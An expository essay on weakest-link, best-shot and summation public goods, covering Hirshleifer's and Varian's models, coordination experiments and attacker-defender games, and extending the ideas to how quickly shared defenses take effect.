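# Weakest-link and best-shot public goods as a model of when defenses arrive

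## Public goods and the ways individual efforts add up to protection

Weakest link and best shot are two rules for how individual efforts combine into a shared level of protection. Under weakest link, the smallest effort sets that level, while under best shot, the largest does. The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the distinction in *Public Choice* in 1983 to explain how much of a shared benefit people supply voluntarily. The rules also apply to how long a group has to wait before its defense works at all, which his model does not address.

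### Public goods and free riding

A public good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they helped pay for it, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. National defense is the usual example. As Zycher explains in *Defense*, an army that protects one resident leaves no less protection for the next. It also protects people who pay little or no tax. Residents must all accept the same amount of defense, even if they value it differently.

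A small example shows why public goods are hard to fund. Suppose a street of 100 households could hire a night watchman for $20 an hour. Each hour of patrol is worth $1 to every household, whether or not it paid, because burglars avoid the whole street. An hour is therefore worth $100 to the street, five times its cost. But a household deciding alone would spend $20 for a benefit of $1, so it keeps its money. If all 100 households reason this way, the street has no watchman, and each household is worse off than if everyone had paid 20 cents for an hour of patrol.

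Economists call this free riding, which means benefiting from a public good while leaving others to pay for it. It need not involve ill will. Each household on the street would like to have the patrol and would be happy for the others to pay for it.

Real people free ride much less than this reasoning predicts. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) offered one explanation, that the reasoning takes for granted how contributions combine. On the street, contributions are added together, but many defenses work differently. An hour paid for by the first house on the street is as good as one paid for by the last, and if one family drops out, the rest can make up the difference.

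### Sum, minimum and maximum

An aggregation rule turns separate contributions into the total protection everyone gets. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) credits Hirshleifer with another name for it, "social composition function". *Hirshleifer's Social Composition Function in Defense Economics* (Sandler, 2006) also uses the term "aggregation technology" for it.

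Write x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ for the contributions of n people, and X for the total that they all enjoy. The three basic rules are then:

- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Suppose Ana contributes 2 units of effort, Ben 5 and Chloe 9. The table shows the total under each rule, then the new total if only one of them adds one unit.

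| Rule | Total | Ana adds 1 | Ben adds 1 | Chloe adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 16 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Best shot | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Under summation, it does not matter who does the extra work. Under weakest link, only Ana can increase the group's protection by doing more, and 10 of the 16 units are wasted because Ben and Chloe could both cut back to 2 without making anyone less safe. Under best shot, only Chloe's effort counts unless Ana or Ben overtakes her, so the 7 units Ana and Ben contribute between them are wasted.

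The rules differ even more sharply when somebody drops out. If Ana contributes nothing, protection falls from 16 to 14 under summation, stays at 9 under best shot, and falls to zero under weakest link.

Hirshleifer recognized that these are extreme cases. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short note correcting a diagram in his original paper, described a range of rules between them. Each rule ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary summation. Giving the smallest contribution a weight of 1 and the others 0 produces weakest link, while putting all the weight on the largest produces best shot. Weights that decline from the smallest contribution to the largest give something between summation and weakest link. With illustrative weights of 1, ½ and ¼ (Hirshleifer gave only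 the general formula), the efforts of Ana, Ben and Chloe come to 2 + 2.5 + 2.25 = 6.75. An extra unit of effort from Ana adds the most to this total, but one from Chloe still adds something.

The rule that applies depends on how a defense fails and may not be obvious from looking at the defense. The economist Varian illustrates this with city walls in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a paper about the reliability of computer systems. If attackers have to batter through a wall whose strength reflects all the work that went into it, the builders' efforts add up, and the rule is summation, which Varian calls "total effort". If the wall varies in height and attackers climb over at the lowest point, the rule is weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the rule is best shot. Varian adds that many systems mix the three.

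Varian's version also separates effort from safety. The rule gives a combined effort, F, and the system holds with probability P(F). Each added unit of F raises that probability by less than the one before. If Ana raises her effort from 2 units to 4 under weakest link, combined effort doubles, but the probability that the system holds does not.

### An island and a missile

Hirshleifer illustrates the weakest-link case with Anarchia, a circular, low-lying island that the sea threatens to flood. Each citizen owns a piece of the coast and decides how high a dike to build there, and no government sets a standard. The sea comes in over the lowest dike and covers everyone's land.

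*Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), a post on an economics blog, retells the story with four landowners called Andy, Babs, Carl and Dawn. If Andy, Babs and Dawn build dikes of 3 meters and Carl builds one of only 1 meter, the average height is 2.5 meters, but a surge of 1.5 meters would pass over Carl's dike and flood the whole island. Andy could not prevent this even by doubling the height of his own dike. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013) therefore stress in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* that neither the average nor the total contribution is the relevant figure on Anarchia.

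Brooks points out a flaw in this story in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Andy could build a dike around all of his own land, including the inland edges. He would then stay dry whatever Carl did, and the two could have different levels of protection, which the weakest-link formula rules out. Brooks gives the example of a square island split down the middle between two owners. Each owner's share of the coast is as long as two sides of the square, and closing off the inland boundary adds a third, so an owner who wants to be independent pays for three sides of wall instead of two. If the neighbor then walls off the remaining coast, the island has five sides of wall, although four would have protected everybody. Cooperation still saves money, but an owner can be protected even if the neighbor builds nothing.

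Brooks is right about the geometry, but how much it weakens the example depends on the number of owners, which Brooks's paper does not calculate. Suppose n owners hold equal slices of a round island that meet at its center. Enclosing a whole slice takes 1 + n/π times as much wall as guarding its coast, which is about 1.6 times as much for two owners, 2.3 for four, and 7.4 for twenty. Neighbors could reduce the cost by sharing inland walls, but in a large group separate protection is still expensive, and most members have to depend on the least careful one. The weakest-link rule fits a defense to the extent that members cannot afford to protect themselves separately.

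Hirshleifer illustrated the best-shot case with missile defense. Several batteries fire at one incoming nuclear missile, which would do so much damage if it landed that all that matters is whether at least one interceptor stops it. Misses don't worsen the outcome, and a second hit on the same missile adds nothing. Protection therefore depends on the quality of the best shot, which gives the case its name.

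Asteroid defense has the same structure on a larger scale. Econ Focus' *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, uses it as the standard example: one country that deflects an asteroid headed for Earth protects all the others, including those with no space program. The article contrasts this with cutting greenhouse gases, where the effect on the atmosphere depends on all countries' combined emissions and no single country's cuts are enough. A small country can help by cutting its own emissions, but it can probably do nothing about an asteroid except hope that a richer country deflects it.

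### How much protection, and when

Hirshleifer built the model to compare what people contribute when each looks after their own interests with what would be best for the group. He had written about disasters for years and wanted to explain, among other things, why they bring out so much unselfish behavior. His answer was that a disaster can push a community toward the weakest-link rule. When everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their part, anyone who shirks is in danger too. More generally, Harrison and Hirshleifer write that theory predicts the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot.

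In all of these results, contributions measured in dike height or hours of work determine the amount of protection. An aggregation rule can also determine when a defense starts to protect people. Some examples in the literature suggest this but do not develop the idea. One standard weakest-link example, which Brooks quotes from an earlier paper by the economist Simon Vicary, is a convoy that crosses the ocean at the speed of its slowest ship. Cartwright and colleagues mention, in a footnote, a group of authors writing chapters for a joint book, where the smallest contribution is that of the slowest author. In both cases the shortfall is in time. The book has to wait for the slowest author's chapter even if that chapter is excellent.

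Applying the rules to dates therefore extends Hirshleifer's model. To see what the extension adds, suppose that three landowners share Anarchia, all want a dike 3 meters high, and all do their share of the work. One finishes after a year and another after two. The third owns marshland where every stone has to come by boat, and needs nine years. Judged by the amount of protection, this is a complete success, since everyone contributed in full and the lowest dike is as high as anyone wanted. Yet the island is open to the sea for nine years, and for the last seven of them two of the three owners have finished dikes that do not keep the sea out.

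If the same three people build interceptors against a missile, again taking one, two and nine years, everyone is safe after the first year, as long as the first interceptor works. Abandoning the third in the eighth year would then change nothing.

So a rule that gives people good reasons to contribute can still produce protection slowly. Those reasons affect whether the third landowner builds, but someone still has to drain the marsh. The last participant may be as eager to finish as the others but be late because they lack money, skilled workers or news of the danger.

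Best shot is not always fast. It removes the wait for the slowest participant, but the temptation to free ride may delay the fastest one. If each of the three leaves the interceptor to the other two, nobody starts and it never gets built. Even a capable and willing actor can be too late. Econ Focus notes that a small push is generally enough to make an asteroid miss the Earth, but only if the push comes far enough in advance. When protection arrives thus depends on when people decide to act and how long the work takes them, and the aggregation rule affects both.

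Faster invention through AI makes these dates matter more, because a dangerous technique and the defense against it could arrive within a few years of each other rather than possibly decades apart. If the defense then works only once the slowest adopter has it, a head start that once seemed long enough may run out before anyone is safe.

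## How each rule changes who contributes and how much

In Varian's model, where a combined effort of F makes the system hold with probability P(F), person i gains vᵢ if it holds and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort. That person can expect a net gain of

P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ

where xᵢ is that person's own effort. The other people's gains do not appear in this expression, so someone who looks only after their own interests ignores them.

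Economists predict what such people will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of efforts in which nobody could gain by changing only their own. They compare it with the social optimum, the set of efforts that gives the group the largest total benefit after subtracting everyone's costs. Underprovision means the equilibrium gives less protection than the optimum.

Varian's paper gives only general formulas, so the figures below are illustrative calculations. Suppose the system holds with probability P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), where x is the units of effort. With no effort it always fails. With one unit it holds 63% of the time, with two 86%, with three 95% and with four 98%. Ana, Ben and Chloe each gain 1 if it holds, and at first each pays 0.05 per unit of effort.

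Suppose Ana had to protect the system alone. At effort x, her chance of failure is e^(−x), and further effort reduces it at that same rate. More effort is worthwhile as long as this rate is above 0.05, so she stops at ln 20, about 3.00 units, and accepts a 5% risk of failure.

### When everyone has the same costs

Under weakest link, if Ben and Chloe each put in 3.00 units, Ana's best reply is to do the same. Any more effort would be wasted, and with any less she would lose more in safety than she saved in effort. The group would also choose 3.00 each. Raising the minimum by one unit takes a unit from each of the three and benefits all three, so the group's added effort and benefit are both three times Ana's, and the balance between them is the same. Varian proves that for any number of identical people, the best weakest-link equilibrium matches the optimum.

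Under best shot, one person supplies 3.00 units and the other two supply nothing. The supplier stops when the remaining risk is 5%, as Ana did alone. But an extra unit costs 0.05 and benefits all three people, so it would be best for the group if the supplier continued until the risk was a third as large. That takes ln 60, or 4.09 units, and gives 98% reliability. The gap widens as the group grows. With 100 people, the optimum is 7.60 units, which gives a failure rate of 1 in 2,000, but in equilibrium the supplier still provides 3.00 units and the failure rate is 1 in 20.

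Hirshleifer concluded in 1983 that, compared with summation, weakest link reduces underprovision and best shot worsens it. These numbers show the first effect but not the second, because summation and best shot both give 3.00 units in total against an optimum of 4.09. The totals match because every unit costs the same, so one person can do all the work at the same total cost as three.

Suppose instead that people tire, so that the marginal cost of effort is 0.05 times the effort a person has already made. Under summation, the three people share the work at about one unit each and reach 95% reliability, compared with an optimum of 98%. Under best shot, one person does all the work and stops at 2.2 units, which gives 89% reliability, compared with an optimum of 95%. Under weakest link, each person also stops at 2.2 units, but this is the optimum for the group. The shortfall is therefore largest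 for best shot (6 percentage points), smaller for summation (3) and zero for weakest link, which matches Hirshleifer's order.

Protection can be weak even when the shortfall is small. With the original constant costs, the optimal reliability is 95% under the weakest-link rule and 98% under the best-shot rule. Varian shows that the weakest-link optimum is always the lower of the two, because each improvement requires work from everybody.

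The weakest-link rule also has many equilibria. If Ben and Chloe put in 1 unit each, Ana has no reason to put in more than 1. If they put in nothing, she should put in nothing either, and the system is certain to fail. Any equal effort from 0 to 3.00 is an equilibrium, and each person's net gain ranges from 0 when everyone puts in nothing to 0.80 when everyone puts in 3.00.

Varian considers the top equilibrium the natural one to expect because everybody prefers it. He also gives an argument from timing, which he credits to Hirshleifer. If people contribute in turn and can see earlier contributions, the first can safely put in 3.00 because the others will then want to match it, so the low equilibria disappear. The claim that the weakest-link rule moderates free riding depends on people reaching the top equilibrium, or at least coming close to it.

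### When costs differ

Now suppose each unit costs Chloe 0.05, Ben 0.10 and Ana 0.20. Acting alone, they would contribute 3.00, 2.30 and 1.61 units. Under weakest link, nobody has a reason to go beyond Ana's 1.61, so the best equilibrium gives 80% reliability. The optimum is 2.15 units each, which gives 88%.

Hirshleifer's 1985 correction describes this gap for two people. On a plot of one person's effort against the other's, the diagonal marks equal efforts. Each person is willing to match the other along it until the less willing one reaches their limit, and Hirshleifer expects them to stop there. The efficient point lies somewhere between that point and the more willing person's limit, a stretch where one can gain only at the other's expense. The correction replaces curves in the original diagram with straight lines, because a person who contributes less gets nothing from the other's surplus,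 but it doesn't change the predicted equilibrium.

In the example, moving from 1.61 units to the optimal 2.15 would raise Chloe's net gain by 0.056 and Ben's by 0.029 but lower Ana's by 0.024. Ana will refuse unless the others compensate her, which they could do because their combined gains exceed her loss.

The table compares the best equilibrium under each rule with the optimum, using constant costs.

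| Rule | Equal costs: equilibrium | Equal costs: optimum | Unequal costs: equilibrium | Unequal costs: optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 95% | 95% | 80% | 88% |
| Best shot | 95% | 98% | 95% | 98% |
| Summation | 95% | 98% | 95% | 98% |

Weakest link had no shortfall when costs were equal, but now that Ben and Chloe's circumstances differ from Ana's, it has the largest, at 8 percentage points against 3. It still does slightly better when measured by effort, since 1.61 is 75% of the optimal 2.15 while 3.00 is 73% of the optimal 4.09, but people who depend on a defense care about how often it fails.

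Varian shows that larger groups widen the difference. Reliability depends on the person with the highest cost under weakest link, and on the person with the lowest cost under summation. Each newcomer may have a higher or lower cost than anyone already in the group, so as a group of people with different costs grows, its reliability tends to fall under weakest link and rise under summation. Reliability also tends to rise under best shot if the person with the lowest cost supplies the effort.

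Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.20. One person alone achieves 87.5% protection on average. A group of ten averages 81% under weakest link and 94% under best shot, and a group of 100 averages 80% and 95%. Weakest link levels off at 80% only because nobody in this example has a cost above 0.20. Someone with a cost above 1 would not find even the first bit of effort worthwhile, so one such person in the group would reduce weakest-link protection to zero.

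### Who supplies the best shot

Varian treats best shot as equivalent to summation, with the person who has the highest ratio of benefit to cost doing all the work. The two rules have the same optimum, because the supplier with the lowest cost should do everything, but their equilibria differ.

Suppose Ben supplies ln 10, or 2.30 units, and the system holds 90% of the time. Under summation, Chloe would add another 0.69 units, because the 5-percentage-point gain in reliability would be worth more to her than the 0.035 it would cost. Ben would then cut back, and the process would continue until Chloe supplied everything.

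If only the largest effort counts, Chloe cannot build on Ben's work. To raise reliability from 90% to 95%, she would have to supply all 3.00 units herself, at a cost of 0.15 for a benefit of 0.05, so she prefers to free ride. Ben cannot do better either, because without him there would be no protection. A true maximum rule therefore has an equilibrium in which reliability is 90% and Chloe contributes nothing, even though she is the most capable and has the lowest costs. Having Ana as the supplier narrowly fails to be an equilibrium, because Chloe would net 0.8002 by taking over and 0.8000 by relying on Ana.

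The best-shot figure of 95% is therefore the most the group can expect from an equilibrium. It may also be unclear who should supply the effort. If costs are again equal at 0.05 and Ana, Ben and Chloe have no way to agree on a supplier, then in one equilibrium each picks an effort at random between 0 and 3.00, and does nothing 22% of the time. Together they put in 4.3 units of effort on average, more than a single supplier would, yet the system holds only 87% of the time. All three do nothing about once in 90 tries.

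Even under summation, the person who does the work may not be the one who could do it at the lowest cost. If Ben gained 4 from a working system instead of 1, his ratio of benefit to cost would be 40 and Chloe's would be 20. Ben would then do all the work, although it would cost him twice as much as it would cost Chloe.

The order in which people act also affects who contributes and how much. If Chloe commits before Ben, she does nothing, knowing that he will then supply 2.30 units. If Ben commits first, he does nothing and Chloe supplies 3.00. Varian concludes that the person with the lower ratio of benefit to cost should move first, because this leaves the job to the person who will do it better.

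### What people do in the laboratory

Harrison and Hirshleifer tested all three rules in the laboratory in 1989. In one version players moved in sequence, and in another they made sealed bids without knowing what the others had chosen. The results of sequential play strongly confirmed the theory under every rule. With sealed bids, players made only partial progress toward the theoretical ideal.

*Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, a book that reviews experiments on economic theory, is less favorable about best shot. It lists the game as one of three in which subgame perfection, a simple theory of selfish players, fails in the laboratory. Subgame perfection requires each player's plan to be in that player's interest at every point in the game, as when Chloe does nothing and leaves the work to Ben. The prediction that the first mover will exploit the second is therefore less certain than it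 looks in the model.

The best-known weakest-link experiment removed the advantage of moving in turn. In van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. After each round they learned the lowest choice in the group. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives the details. The subjects were undergraduates at Texas A&M University, and each round paid a student

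$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort)

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. All seven levels are equilibria, and everyone is best off at 7.

The students' efforts varied widely at first, then quickly fell toward the lowest level, 1. By the tenth round, 72% of students were choosing 1. The minimum was 1 in all seven sessions after the third round.

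Confusion about the rules does not explain this. When the experimenters made effort free, 84% of the students chose 7 immediately, and 96% did so by the fifth round. The experimenters then restored the original cost, and within five rounds 84% were choosing 1, even though they had just seen nearly everyone choose 7.

Some of the same students then played in pairs, with the same payoffs. When partners stayed together, 12 of 14 pairs reached the best equilibrium, but when the experimenters changed the pairs every round, efforts varied without a clear trend. Crawford suggests that players in fixed pairs tried to influence each other's later choices, while players whose partners changed mainly used past rounds to predict what would happen next.

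*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collects results from several experiments of this type. The table shows how groups did in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Everyone chose 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

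Adding a third person already does most of the damage, although there are few groups behind some of the rows.

The cause is that the students knew the rules and the payoffs but not what the others would choose, which economists call strategic uncertainty. This uncertainty matters much more in larger groups. Suppose a student expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. Under these payoffs, choosing 7 is the better bet only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is at least 50%. A student with one partner therefore needs to be 50% confident in that person, while a student with 15 others who decide independently needs to be about 95% confident in each.

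Crawford makes a related point about stability, using a simpler game with two effort levels, high and low. In a large group playing together, universal high effort is an equilibrium, but if one person chooses low effort, everyone else does better by choosing it too. If the same people meet in random pairs, high effort remains the better choice as long as fewer than half of them have switched to low effort.

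These results count against the assumption that a group will reach the best weakest-link equilibrium because everybody prefers it. The students had equal costs and benefits, so there was no one with higher costs, like Ana, to hold them back. They still ended up with the lowest level of protection available. In a real group, the member with the highest cost limits how much protection the group can reach, and mistrust can keep the group well below that limit.

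### Growing a group slowly

Weber noticed that large firms and communities manage to coordinate, and that few of them started large. His experiment tested whether a small group could form good habits and keep them as it grew. The students imagined they were writing a joint report and chose how much time to spend on their own section. The payoffs were 40 cents lower than in the original experiment, so a student who chose 7 could lose money.

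In five control sessions, 12 students played together from the start, and the lowest choice fell to 1 in all five. In the other twelve sessions, two students began and the rest joined on a schedule everyone knew, almost always one at a time. In nine of these, newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round, and everyone knew that they had. In the remaining three, newcomers waited in another room and arrived without this information.

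Groups whose newcomers could see the group's history sometimes kept a high minimum as they grew. Three of these nine groups kept a minimum of 7 up to 12 members, which no control group achieved in any round. Two more kept a minimum of 3 or higher for at least two rounds at full size. Three had collapsed to 1 by the time the twelfth member arrived, and another reached full size with a minimum of 4 but soon fell too. All three groups whose newcomers did not know the history collapsed before growing beyond eight members.

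The evidence is suggestive, with only 17 sessions. Because members of a group influence one another, Weber also compared whole sessions instead of individual choices. In that comparison, the advantage of growth with history over starting large was only weakly significant. In a follow-up, he let student managers decide how quickly to expand their groups. All four expanded too fast and saw the minimum drop. Two started again more slowly and reached 12 members with minimums of 6 and 7.

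A record of past behavior helps a group if the record is good. In one of the groups that failed, the minimum had fallen by one each time somebody joined, so members began to expect the fall and lowered their efforts in advance.

### From students to states and firms

Some coordination should be easier for states deciding on vaccination programs than for students choosing numbers in an experiment, partly because states have more to gain relative to the cost. In the original experiment, effort cost half of what it could bring in, so a student facing 15 others needed to be about 95% confident in each of them. If effort had cost only a twentieth, about 82% would have been enough. But the required confidence rises with the number of participants. With 190 others, roughly the number of countries in the world, it is 98% even at the lower cost.

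Unlike the students, states and firms can also talk to each other. This may help less than hoped, since Weber cites experiments in which large groups struggled to coordinate even with communication. Seeing what others have done is more convincing than hearing what they intend, and Harrison and Hirshleifer's sequential games suggest that it works better. A country can watch its neighbor build a dike, but it will find it harder to check the neighbor's laboratory inspections or computer security.

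States and firms also don't always know one another's costs. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, analyze weakest-link groups in which each member knows only its own. Their motivating example is two countries trying to keep weapons from a common enemy, each with its own secret intelligence. Even the best equilibrium is then inefficient, because each member cuts back a little in case another's high costs make the extra effort useless, and each expects the others to cut back for the same reason.

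Members who don't know each other's costs may contribute nothing, even when they would contribute if they did. Suppose each of two members has a cost per unit of protection that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the marginal value of protection to each starts at 1 and falls steadily to zero at one unit. If they knew each other's costs, they could each provide a third of a unit on average. If they don't, Barbieri and Malueg's formula implies that both provide nothing. Barbieri and Malueg find that exchanging exact cost figures solves the problem, because everyone can then match the level that the highest-cost member prefers. But if members can report only whether their situation is broadly favorable, honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium.

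Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter (2010) point out in *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination* that most experiments study individuals, while in practice teams often have to coordinate with other teams. They report that teams coordinate more efficiently than individuals. This gives some reason to expect better coordination from ministries and companies than from individual students, though an organization has internal disagreements that a small laboratory team does not.

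Effort in the real world also lasts longer than effort in the experiment. A student who chose 7 in one round could choose 1 in the next, but a finished dike is still there the following year, so a country that has built one cannot easily reduce its contribution. It cannot recover the money either, which gives it a reason to wait until it is sure the others will build too. If every country waits, a defense that all of them want starts late.

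Finally, some groups can choose their members. *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) studied a game in which players could leave their group, groups could merge, and larger groups could earn more. Most communities ended up with large, efficient groups. Small groups first established a norm of maximum effort and did not panic at occasional dips. People who had doubted them eventually joined.

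Firms in an industry could copy this by admitting only partners that meet a standard, provided the members can protect themselves without the firms they leave out. Weber's method also requires that a small group can succeed on its own, as his first two students could by earning the full reward before the third arrived. Two countries that eliminate a disease at home can also benefit early if they can control their borders. Two landowners on Anarchia who have finished their dikes have no such early success to show the third.

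## Attackers who need only one opening

A flood reaches every dike on Anarchia at once, but a burglar, a hacker or an enemy army can choose where to strike. If the defender has to hold every front and the attacker needs to break through only one, the defender has a weakest-link problem, because holding 99 fronts out of 100 is worth nothing. The attacker has a best-shot problem, because only the most successful attack matters. This applies when a breach anywhere harms the whole system, whereas if only the victim suffers, it is a weakest-target problem.

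*Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies* (Arce, Kovenock and Roberson, 2012) illustrates the imbalance with a statement the Irish Republican Army made in the 1980s, after it bombed the Brighton hotel where Margaret Thatcher was staying but failed to kill her. The group said that she would have to be lucky every time, and added, "We only have to be lucky once."

Suppose a defender has 100 fronts and holds each with 99% probability. If the attacker strikes all of them and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 100 hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, the defender would have to cut the failure rate at each front from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

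This calculation assumes that the attacker strikes everywhere and that the 99% stays fixed whatever the two sides do. An attacker who could strike only one front, chosen at random, would fail 99% of the time. Economists therefore model both sides as choosing how much effort to spend and where.

### When defense stops being worthwhile

A contest success function gives each side's chance of winning a front based on both sides' efforts there. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, use the lottery version, in which each side's chance equals its share of the total effort. A defender who puts in 3 units of effort against an attacker's 1 holds the front 75% of the time. Neither side recovers its effort, whether it wins or loses. The defender gains v_D for holding every front, and the attacker gains v_A for breaking through at least one.

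Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, restate the equilibrium and prove that it is the only one. If v_D is at least (n − 1) × v_A, where n is the number of fronts, both sides spread their effort evenly across the fronts, and the defender holds each front with probability v_D/(v_D + v_A). If there are too many fronts for this condition to hold, the defender sometimes makes no effort and lets the attacker win.

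The table applies their formulas to a defender who gains 200 from success and an attacker who gains 40.

| Fronts | Defender fights | Each front holds if defended | All fronts hold, overall | Defender's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | 83% | 83% | 139 |
| 2 | always | 83% | 69% | 93 |
| 4 | always | 83% | 48% | 32 |
| 6 | always | 83% | 33% | 0 |
| 11 | 50% of the time | 91% | 18% | 0 |
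| 100 | 5% of the time | 99% | 2% | 0 |

With six fronts, the defender outspends the attacker five to one at every front and still expects no net gain. It spends 67 for a one-in-three chance of a prize worth 200. Clark and Konrad find that enough fronts will eliminate the defender's expected gain even when defense has an advantage at each one.

Reducing effort does not help. If the defender halved its effort at all six fronts, each would still hold 71% of the time, but all six would hold together only 13% of the time. The defender would save 33 in effort and lose about 40 in expected benefit. Because a weak defense usually fails somewhere, the defender does best either to defend every front properly or to give up.

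With more than six fronts, neither always fighting nor always giving up works for the defender. If it always fought, the attacker would put in enough effort to make fighting not worthwhile. If it always gave up, the attacker could win with almost no effort, and defense would then take little enough effort to be worthwhile again. In equilibrium, the defender therefore chooses at random whether to fight or give up. With 100 fronts, it fights only one time in twenty. When it does fight, it holds each front 99% of the time and all of them 37% of the time, as in the opening calculation.

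### Why one attack can be enough

In the lottery version, the attacker has a reason to strike every front, because each one is another chance to win by luck. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) uses the auction version, in which whoever spends more at a front always wins it. The attacker then strikes at most one front, choosing at random which front to strike and how much to spend there.

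A second strike adds nothing because the defender can put the same random amount on every front. If that amount is 20, an attack of 25 succeeds at the first front, so the attacker does not need another, while an attack of 15 would fail at every front. A given attack would have the same result on every front, so multiplying their separate chances, as in the 37% calculation, gives the wrong answer.

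Having more fronts still hurts the defender, because it has to devote the same resources to protecting each one. With n fronts, its net gain is v_D − n × v_A, or zero if that is negative. If v_D is 200 and v_A is 40, the defender gains 40 from defending four fronts and nothing from defending five or more.

In the four-front case, the attacker also doesn't attack at all 20% of the time. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why periods of intense terrorism are infrequent. The usual explanation is that terrorists lack the resources to attack all the time, but they may also hold back because of how the two sides' strategies interact. A quiet year is therefore weak evidence that the attacker has run out of resources.

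### Colonel Blotto and fixed budgets

In the models above, each side can put in as much effort as it wants. In a Colonel Blotto game, each side instead has a fixed budget to divide among several fronts, and the side that commits more to a front wins it. The mathematician Émile Borel described the game in 1921, and Gross and Wagner named it in a 1950 memorandum for the US Air Force. Their solution for two fronts remained the state of the art until 2006, when the economist Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal budgets and three or more equally valuable fronts.

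In the classic game, each side tries to win as many fronts as possible. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, also give the solution for a defender who must hold all of them. With a budget of X for the defender and Y for the attacker, and n fronts, the probability that the defender succeeds is

- 1 − nY/(2X) if X is at least nY
- X/(2nY) if X is less than nY

With n fronts, the defender does as well as it would in the simplified classic game against an attacker with n times the budget. Suppose the defender's budget is X = 10 and the attacker's is Y = 1. The defender succeeds 75% of the time with 5 fronts, but only 25% of the time with 20. If only the share of fronts held mattered, it could expect to hold 95% of them in both cases.

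The two sides' strategies explain these numbers. With 5 fronts, the defender picks a random amount between 0 and 4 and puts that same amount on every front, using 10 in total on average. The attacker does nothing half the time. Otherwise it strikes one random front with a random force between 0 and 4. It uses 1 on average, counting the times it does nothing. Each strike has an even chance of success, so the attacker breaks through 25% of the time.

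With 20 fronts, the attacker always strikes, using a force between 0 and 2. Matching that range on all 20 fronts would take a total force of 20 on average, twice the defender's budget, so the defender defends only half the time. It wins half of those contests, or 25% overall.

To get back to 75% with 20 fronts, the defender would need a budget of 40. To hold 100 fronts 99% of the time, it would need 5,000 times the attacker's budget.

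These figures use the simplifying assumption that each side has to keep to its budget only on average. Paarporn and Marden report that this makes little difference in the classic game when there are ten or more fronts, but it can make a large difference when the defender has to hold everything. If the attacker could never spend more than 1, a defender with 2 on each of five fronts would succeed every time instead of 75% of the time. The formula suits an attacker who can save up for an occasional large strike.

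A defender also does better if it can use the same resources against different threats. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, replace the fronts with types of attack, such as phishing and malware, and let some defensive resources work against more than one type. Suppose the attacker has a budget of 1 for each of two types, and the defender has 8 units that work only against phishing and 2 that work only against malware. Their formula gives the defender a 69% chance of success. If all 10 units worked equally well against both, the chance would be 80%.

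### How people attack and defend in the laboratory

Kovenock and colleagues tested the lottery and auction versions on 96 students at Purdue University. An attacker and a defender each divided tokens among four targets. The defender's prize was 200 tokens, and the attacker's was 40 in some rounds and 80 in others. Students switched roles halfway through each set of 20 rounds and faced a randomly chosen opponent in every round.

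The table compares their behavior with the theory. The predicted success rates are calculations from the equilibrium formulas.

| Version | Attacker's prize | Attacker succeeds: theory | Attacker succeeds: observed | At most one target attacked: theory | At most one target attacked: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 40 | 40% | 33% | 100% | 89% |
| Auction | 80 | 69% | 68% | 100% | 81% |
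| Lottery | 40 | 52% | 51% | 0% | 54% |
| Lottery | 80 | 74% | 68% | 0% | 51% |

In the auction version, attackers mostly did what the theory predicts. In the lottery version, the theory predicts that they will attack all four targets equally, but more than half the time they attacked one or none. They attacked all four only 24% of the time when the prize was 40 and 32% when it was 80. Kovenock and colleagues think students found it natural to concentrate on one target because they needed only one success.

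It is less clear how much this mistake cost them. When the prize was 40 and heavy spenders were excluded, attackers who struck one target would have earned an average of 3.8 tokens against a typical defender, compared with 6.7 for those who struck all four. When Kovenock and colleagues included the heavy spenders, the averages were nearly equal, at 2.8 and 3.1 tokens.

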